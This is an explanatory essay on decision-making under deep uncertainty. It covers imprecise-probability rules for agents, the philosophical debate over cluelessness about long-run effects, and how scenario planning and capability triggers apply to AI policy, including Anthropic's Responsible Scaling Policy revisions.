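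A precise agent is just as sensitive to its numbers, though less visibly. If e is 0.35, an agent with p = 0.6 defers, because deferring is worth 2.5 and acting is worth 2. An agent with p = 0.7 acts, because acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 3.5. If the evidence can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, whether the agent asks a human depends on an arbitrary choice of prior, and its behaviour doesn't show this.

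Precise agents can also take large gambles on tiny probabilities. Suppose a scheme costs 50 and has a one in a million chance of gaining 100 million. Its expected value is 50, so an expected utility maximiser with unbounded utilities accepts. If the true chance is one in ten million, the expected value is −40, and the agent could not realistically gather enough experience to tell which figure is right. A Gamma-maximin agent that allows for both figures declines.

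But the same agent is more easily deterred by small chances of large losses. Suppose a harmless-looking act gains 50 but has between a one in ten million and a one in a million chance of losing 100 million. The Gamma-maximin agent refuses because the lowest expected value is −50, while a precise agent that uses the lower probability accepts. Limiting how good or bad any outcome can be reduces both problems, as it did in the economics of climate catastrophe.

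One compromise is to let an agent act on precise probabilities when it has plenty of relevant records, and otherwise ask a person whenever its credal set leaves the choice open, as a credal classifier can with a doubtful leaf. This avoids most of the paralysis and relies less on the agent's choice among unranked options. But an agent that asks about every doubtful case may tire its overseer into approving things without reading them, and once the error rate passes 0.3 in the illustration, deferring is no longer the best option throughout the range.

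## What can guide someone who cannot foresee long-run effects?

Nobody can tell a donor how a gift will affect the world in a thousand years. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Even trivial acts have large effects. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive that day, and those children and their descendants will do things that nobody can predict. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) repeats a priest's story that the priest's predecessor, as a boy, pulled the young Adolf Hitler out of the Danube. If most of an act's consequences are hidden like this, we seem to be clueless, meaning that we have no justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences.

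### Simple cluelessness

Greaves (2016) argues in *Cluelessness* that distant effects neither fade away nor cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation, so the effects don't fade. Random effects also tend to leave a larger total, good or bad, as their number grows. If each one is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total is on average about 8 away from zero after 100 effects and about 80 away after 10,000. With 10,000 effects, the hidden total would be larger in size than a visible benefit of 10 about 92% of the time.

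Decisions depend on expected value, though, and the hidden effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the two stories deserve the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the acts, so the choice depends on the visible benefit.

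Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. As with the farmer's equal weighting, the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves replies that this objection refutes only an unrestricted principle. Medical statisticians often start from a flat prior, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a diagnosis. She admits we don't yet know how to state the right restriction.

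*The Cluelessness Objection* agrees with her, because it would be strange to expect that saving an arbitrary person now is more likely to cause genocides in the distant future than to prevent them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between these cases and harder ones fails. But the old lady's case does seem symmetric, which is enough to stop Lenman's objection from applying to every act.

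### Complex cluelessness

In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex, we have some reasons to think that one act's long-run effects are systematically better, others to think they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example comes from effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Charity evaluators recommend giving bednets to people at risk of malaria, mostly because the nets save young children. Saving children may enlarge the population, though parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. A larger population might strain the environment or speed up innovation. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

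These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't appeal to symmetry to cancel them out. Greaves suggests representing the donor's beliefs by a credal set whose members imply different answers about which act is best. She then asks why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If the rule permits both acts, the donor is in much the same position as Buridan's ass between two equal haystacks and could pick either without worry. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each act is permitted.

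She also notes that everyday decisions have the same structure. People choose degrees, have children and give up caffeine despite conflicting reasons that they can't weigh exactly, and few feel paralysed. Perhaps donors shouldn't feel paralysed either, or perhaps their discomfort comes from something other than conflicting reasons.

### A malaria charity and a wish

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges special experiences for seriously ill children. An average wish cost about $7,500, while GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Judged by these effects alone, the malaria charity is clearly better.

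But the long-run effects could outweigh the near-term benefits. Nick Bostrom has estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a donation that saves one life does more harm than good if it raises the risk by more than one part in ten thousand trillion. Nobody can rule out an effect that small in either direction. Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable credal set contains at least one distribution that favours Make-A-Wish over the malaria charity. Maximality requires a preference only when every distribution in the set agrees, so someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer either charity.

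E-admissibility gives the same result when these are the only two options, but adding others may change it. Under a distribution where bednets do worse because they lead to harmful population growth, a family-planning charity would probably do better than Make-A-Wish. If, under each distribution, some option does better than Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility excludes Make-A-Wish, while maximality may still permit it. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking projects have failed.

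He admits that he can't prove the credal set must be so wide, and he doesn't insist on maximality. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual recommendations are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives the long run its full weight and doesn't understate our uncertainty.

### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the problem worse, since many of an act's possible consequences haven't occurred to anyone. Steele and Stefansson give a historical example. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal seemed a viable alternative to some people. Hydropower now looks like the right choice, and one of the best reasons for it is climate change, which the decision-makers did not consider.

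DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

- Normative: to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- Conceptual: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason, and neither a precise number nor a best guess can supply one.
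- Empirical: our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies preferring one act to another. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

Critics of the normative premise say that some acts are obviously better than others, so an argument that implies otherwise must be mistaken. DiGiovanni replies that we can't see that an act's total consequences are better, as we might see that a child has recovered. That judgement is only as good as our grounds for weighing the consequences. This is a fair reply to someone who feels sure about the next million years, but the critics can still be more confident that saving children is good than that an abstract premise is true.

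A common objection to the conceptual premise is that it proves too much. Nobody has listed every way a sandwich might kill them, yet people eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how food affects the body and have a long record of eating it safely, and that acts become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Critics respond that unknown dangers lie outside our models, so we can't know that there are fewer of them in a sandwich than in the distant future. But a record of billions of harmless meals is much better evidence than anything we have about the distant future, and the difference is large enough to matter even if it is one of degree.

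Critics of the empirical premise say that the effects we haven't thought of should cancel out in expectation, because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction is different from having reason to think the two sides are exactly equal. Discovering one new effect usually gives us evidence about the others, so the two sides no longer balance. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample, for example because people notice the ones that interest them. This reply seems right where the reasons on each side differ in kind, as with bednets. It doesn't undermine Greaves's treatment of the old lady, where each possible effect has a matching opposite.

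### Testing the procedures on one case

Suppose an act gives a neighbour a sure benefit of 10 and also has a far-off effect whose expected value ranges from −100 to +100 across the credal set. The act's total expected value then ranges from −90 to 110, while doing nothing is worth 0. Bracketing, the last row in the table, means setting aside the effects one is clueless about.

| Procedure | Advice | Reason |
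|---|---|---|
| Maximality | either | the act could be better or worse than 0 |
| Gamma-maximin | do nothing | the lower expectations are −90 and 0 |
| Minimax regret | act | the largest regret is 90 for acting and 110 for doing nothing |
| Best guess at the middle of the range | act | 10 is more than 0 |
| Robust satisficing, target 0 | do nothing | doing nothing always meets the target |
| Robust satisficing, target 5 | act | doing nothing never meets the target |
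| Bracketing | act | the neighbour gains 10 |

### Acting on a best guess

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, defends precise probabilities in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He objects that under maximality a single distribution can prevent us from ranking two options, however implausible it is compared with the others. Belief inertia can make this problem persist however much evidence arrives. Lewis thinks that if we have any sense of which distributions are more plausible, we should use it to form one estimate.

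His main evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro by the start of 2019, although he knew almost nothing about most of the countries. None did, so his penalty for inaccuracy was 0.02, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.5. His average penalty across all his forecasts was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the typical forecaster on the same questions. So people who make quick, precise guesses on difficult political questions usually do better than chance, and someone who refused to guess would have turned down good bets.

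Lewis argues that guesses about the long run involve the same sort of reasoning as short-range forecasts. They also need to be only slightly better than chance to be worth acting on. If guesses about effects of size 100 are right 51% of the time, acting on them gains 2 on average. But if they are right 49% of the time, acting on them loses 2, and no one has ever checked a guess about the next ten thousand years. DiGiovanni replies that success at short-range forecasting is weak evidence of skill at long-run guesses, and that intuitions about the long run may systematically follow something other than the truth. The forecasting record is a good reason to give precise probabilities for next year's elections, but it gives much less support to estimates of whether economic growth will be good for civilisation in the end.

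Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2025) extend the precise approach to unawareness by adding a catch-all state, with its own probability and value, for everything the chooser hasn't thought of. They compare us with people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because they had no idea how much good science would do. But what was rational for them depended on what they could know.

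The value of the catch-all, which covers the outcomes we cannot list, is hard to choose. Suppose the outcomes we can list are worth 10 on average and have a total probability of 0.8, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.2 and a value of u. The act's expected value is 8 + 0.2u, so it is better than doing nothing, valued at 0, only if u is above −40. A chooser can sometimes estimate u from the surprises that followed similar decisions, such as releasing an insect to control a weed. For the whole future there are no similar decisions to learn from, and the value she picks will largely decide whether the act comes out better than doing nothing.

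Lewis also suggests asking which credences would change with more thought, advice that doesn't depend on precise probabilities being right. Nobody can find out which hand movements prevent hurricanes, but it may be possible to learn something about whether population growth is good or bad in the long run. He thinks effective altruists should spend more time on that question because it matters much more than the exact number of lives a bednet saves. In the meantime, the donor still has to decide where to give.

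### Heuristics, satisficing and other moral reasons

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that clueless people can rationally use heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the information. In the case above, the rule "ignore effects more than a century away" favours acting. Simple rules save time, and they can work better than a detailed calculation based on poor estimates. DiGiovanni replies that a rule gives us reason to expect better total consequences only if we have grounds to believe it tracks them, and a good record over decades doesn't provide such grounds for the far future. Using a heuristic can still be sensible when deliberation takes a lot of time or effort and is unlikely to help, but this is a weaker claim than that the heuristic leads to better total consequences.

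Thorstad and Mogensen also examined robust satisficing, which means choosing the act that is good enough under the widest range of distributions. It resembles the planners' search for plans that perform reasonably well in many futures. In the table, the advice depends on what counts as good enough. A target of 0 favors doing nothing, which always meets it, while the act meets it over only 55% of the range. A target of 5 favors the act, which meets it over about 52% of the range, while doing nothing never does. Measuring a share of the range also requires weights for the distributions, and a credal set doesn't supply them. Mogensen has said that he and Thorstad weren't particularly convinced by rules of this kind.

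Another suggestion is to decide by other moral reasons. A person who cannot rank her options by their total consequences can still keep promises, avoid lying and help those in front of her. This doesn't work if she adds those reasons to the consequences. Suppose she promised to help her neighbour and counts keeping the promise as worth 3. The act's value then ranges from −87 to 113 instead of −90 to 110, which still leaves the two options unranked. To reach a decision this way, she has to set aside the consequences she is clueless about and use only the remaining considerations.

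### Bracketing

Bracketing applies that idea to the consequences themselves, by basing a choice only on the ones we are not clueless about. Sylvester Kollin and co-authors developed it as a formal theory in 2025. It starts by dividing the consequences among units, such as people. It then has two forms:

- Bottom-up: find the people for whom the act is clearly better or clearly worse, and add up the effects on them alone.
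- Top-down: look for the largest group of people for whom the total effect is clear, and follow the verdict for that group.

An effect is clear if it has the same direction under every distribution in the credal set. The table shows three versions of the case, where x could be anything from −100 to +100.

| Version | Neighbour | First stranger | Second stranger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | x | 0 | 10 + x |
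| Linked | 10 | x | −15 − x | −5 |
| Conflicting | 10 − x | x | −10 − x | −x |

In the original version both forms recommend acting, because only the neighbour's gain is clear. They disagree in the linked version, where the effect on each stranger is unclear but together the strangers are certain to lose 15. Under the top-down form we count all three people, find a certain loss of 5, and do nothing. Under the bottom-up form only the neighbour counts, so we act. Kollin and co-authors reject the bottom-up form, and a certain total loss is a strong objection to it for anyone who cares about the sum. Its defenders answer that our reasons to help come from individual people, and only the neighbour has a clear interest in the choice.

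The top-down form has a different problem in the conflicting version. The neighbour and the first stranger together gain exactly 10, while the two strangers together lose exactly 10. These groups support opposite choices, but they are the same size and no larger group has a clear total. The bottom-up form doesn't help either, because the effect on each person is unclear.

Both forms also depend on the choice of units. Suppose the certain benefit of 10 and the effect x both happen to the neighbour, one today and the other in thirty years. If the units are people, the effect on the neighbour is unclear. If they are moments in people's lives, today's benefit is clear and bracketing recommends acting. Bracketing also ignores how lopsided an unclear effect is. If the far-off effect ranged from −100 to +1, both forms would still recommend acting because of the 10, although almost the whole range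 is bad. Someone who uses bracketing needs a reason to set such a range aside, since it seems to count against acting.

### The 2026 essay competition

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website for the movement, invited essays attacking DiGiovanni's argument and received 76. The three judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, awarded prizes to three essays but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own work, so this verdict is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, and the judges' specific objections to the essays are more informative.

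Thornley's essay uses the fact that if an act is best under no distribution, some mixture of other acts is usually better, just as a coin toss between A and B was better than the farmer's contract C. Suppose one donation speeds up population growth, another slows it by as much, and each also does a small, certain good. If we toss a coin between them, the effects on population cancel in expectation and the small good remains, whatever the probability that growth is good for the future. So we are justified in preferring the coin toss to giving nothing, contrary to the conclusion that no such preference is ever justified. Thornley suggests excluding acts that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best under some distribution.

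One judge accepted that this could narrow the options in theory, but thought being best under a single distribution was very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause. He didn't want such weak support to override other moral views. He also doubted that we can tell which acts are never best, or that people with imprecise credences must prefer to randomise. The example of the two donations is easy only because it has one unknown quantity and two exactly opposite effects.

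Magnus Vinding objected that maximality changes its verdict too abruptly. If the far-off effect ranged from −9 to +100, the act would be worth at least 1 and we should do it. Adding a single distribution at −11 would leave the options unranked. He proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act:

(difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges) / (sum of half the width of each range)

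The original case scores 10/100 = 0.1, a slight preference for acting. If the far-off effect instead ranges from −100 to +1, the score is −39.5/50.5, or about −0.78, a strong preference for doing nothing. Unlike bracketing and maximality, the formula distinguishes the two cases.

Mogensen doubted the formula because maximality answers a yes-or-no question, whether one act is preferable to another, and it isn't clear what a degree of preferability would mean. Another judge thought the edges of our credal sets are too vague for us to calculate such scores, and raised the serious objection that the formula violates independence. Suppose one act is worth 1 and another 0, and we add the same unknown effect, from −100 to +100, to both. The better act is still better by exactly 1 whatever the effect is, but the formula now gives a score of only 1/200. Comparing the acts under each distribution,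 as maximality does, avoids this mistake. The judge suggested using the midpoint of the differences between the acts instead, but that rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The other prize-winning essay defended bottom-up bracketing and moved DiGiovanni somewhat towards that view. He still doubted that the best versions of bracketing would give practical advice. Bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and setting aside the unclear effects doesn't tell a donor how to weigh those two groups against each other.

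## Can these methods guide AI policy?

A government regulating AI looks less far ahead than a donor who worries about the next thousand years, but experts disagree about even the next five. AI policy is deeply uncertain in all three of the ways RAND lists, because people disagree about how to model the situation, what probabilities to assign and how to value the outcomes.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

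The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

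The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. It forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the group gives mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario.

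These dates are not directly comparable, because the milestones differ and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development. Still, one of its forecasters gives the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030. He also thinks that once AI speeds up hardware research, it would be quite unlikely to take more than another five years to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That points to the mid-2030s or earlier, by which time the median expert on the other panel puts the chance of AGI at well below 25%.

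The group's simplest model shows how much depends on the inputs. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work now, A the factor that corresponds to the automated coder, and D the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Then

months to go = D × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo sets A at 20. The table varies the other two inputs within the evidence he discusses.

| Source of the current speed-up | u | D | Months to go |
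|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff | 4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Low end of a study by METR, which measures AI capabilities | 1.04 | 5 | 44 |

Kokotajlo thinks the staff probably overestimate their speed-up and that 1.04 is close to a lower bound. People also disagree about the model itself. Another of the group's methods extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, but the forecasters concede that nobody knows what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

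People also disagree about values. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the debates over AGI strategy as polarised. Two officials with the same forecasts could still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical research.

### Four paths to 2030

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible.

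| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work with a computer and correct some of their errors | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks | Doubling of computing power on chips |
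| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A large part of the difference comes from whether AI will speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records across many subjects, gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios.

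### Few published applications

After listing scenarios, planners run each policy through them to find where it fails. Published work of this kind on AI policy is scarce. Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, reports having seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance and proposes a model that would test policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. In a 2025 chapter, Lempert uses robust decision making to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that holds up across many futures. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent analysis for AI policies such as licensing, liability rules and limits on computing power.

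The closest candidate is the AI Futures Project's model, which can now estimate how policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development would affect the pace of progress. However, the project uses the model mainly to forecast, and weights its methods to produce a single probability distribution.

RAND has tried a form of scenario planning that uses people instead of simulations. Rich Girven describes two-hour exercises in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders respond to a crisis involving AGI, such as a cyberattack or an AI agent that nobody controls. In about a year, his team ran 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, with roughly 13 people per session. The exercises are meant to identify the decisions and playbooks a government would need. They are less suited to comparing policies, because it is hard to tell whether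 the policy or the players caused a bad outcome.

Other work offers only general principles. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends adaptive management, which environmental agencies use. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) combines risk tiers and conditional controls with regular revision, arguing that governance cannot depend on one forecast. Both proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests one policy against another.

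### Capability thresholds as signposts

AI developers have gone further than governments in using triggers. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. In the planners' terms, the test result is a signpost and the threshold is a trigger.

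Some thresholds have worked as early triggers should, by prompting companies to act before a danger was proven. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The record is worse when the response is expensive. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had not yet faced that situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what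 it recommends for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that an escape clause had always made the pause conditional, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They think admitting the constraint is better than retaining a promise the company would not honour. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Both views can be right, and for a planner, both imply that if a trigger's response would heavily burden one party, someone else needs to enforce it.

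Measurement has also been a problem. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, the ability to compress two years of progress into one. The first policy had also called for an early-warning margin covering a sixfold increase in scaling, which served the same purpose as starting a new flood wall well before the old one becomes inadequate. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

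Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, according to the change log in version 3.4. Planners recommend regular revision, but in the Thames plan the agency that revises the dates doesn't profit from delay. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and pays for the response.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, makes clear that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Because the decision is left to the company, outsiders can't plan around it as they could around a trigger. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem, but they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

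### A worked choice with invented numbers

Suppose a government can require licences for powerful AI models now, wait, or monitor progress and require licences when agreed triggers occur. The payoffs below are invented.

| Policy | Fast progress | Slow progress | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License now | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
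| Monitor with triggers | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, although it is never the best policy in hindsight. It also has the highest expected value when the probability of fast progress is between 0.25 and 0.75, so officials whose estimates differ but fall within that range can agree to monitor.

If the trigger fires too late, monitoring yields −1 instead of 6 under fast progress. Its regret rises to 9, the highest of the three. Waiting is also better than monitoring in both states (0 versus −1 and 10 versus 8), because the government has paid for monitoring and gained nothing from it.

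If fast and slow progress are equally likely, licensing now and waiting are each worth 5. Monitoring is worth 3.5 + 3.5t, where t is the chance that the trigger fires in time under fast progress, so it is the best choice when t is above 3/7, or about 43%. The evidence on thresholds doesn't settle whether real triggers would be that reliable. If the trigger also always fired under slow progress, reducing monitoring's payoff there from 8 to 2, monitoring would have a largest regret of 8, no better than the alternatives. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

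### There is no tested model to explore

The Californian water agency could simulate 200 futures because engineers understand roughly what happens to a reservoir when rainfall drops by 10%. The answers to similar questions about AI are disputed. Bengio and colleagues find very little empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own research, and say that the link between scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and real-world performance is poorly understood.

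Analysts could still use several rival models to look for policies that fail in all of them. This requires only that each model be a serious possibility. But Drescher warns that if many research groups adapted the same base model, their models would all share its blind spots.

### Rivals react to the plan

AI developers and governments respond to one another's plans, whereas a drought does not get worse because a water agency has prepared for it. If licensing in one country drove developers abroad, the 8 for licensing under fast progress might fall to 3. That change alone would make licensing worse than monitoring in both states, but the 6 for monitoring would also fall, because its trigger leads to the same licences.

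Uncertainty about thresholds makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophic climate threshold. When the players didn't know where the threshold was, or what crossing it would do, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted the group to succeed. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. The registry would address Anthropic's complaint because each company could see what the others had promised. But enforcing the bonds would require someone to determine that a trigger has occurred, which the developers already find difficult with their own models.

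Analysts can include rivals in a simulation. Lempert's climate example uses agent-based modelling, in which many simulated decision-makers respond to conditions and to one another. But a real company could study a published model, predict what policymakers will do and act first, as Drescher warns. This makes the problem closer to a game than to a choice under ignorance, and a plan robust against every simulated scenario may still fail against an opponent who looks for a scenario the analysts left out.

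### Too little time to adapt

Adaptive plans depend on having time to respond after a trigger. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. A regulator who had set a trigger at two hours to get warning before three would have had none, because the measurement passed both at the same time.

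The longer a response takes, the further below the dangerous level its trigger must be. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months. If a licensing law takes two years to pass and enforce, the trigger has to be at about a tenth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months, it would have to be at 1/64. Few politicians would accept a costly law because of a system still so far from dangerous, but waiting risks harms that cannot be undone, such as the release of a new pathogen.

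Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Governments can ease it by doing the slow parts of the response in advance. If they had already trained inspectors, written the licensing rules and passed a law that a trigger would activate, the response might take six months instead of two years. The trigger could then be set at about half the dangerous level with a seven-month doubling time, or about a third with a four-month one. Like the land that the Thames plan secures for future defences, these preparations would cost far less than the full policy if progress turned out to be slow.
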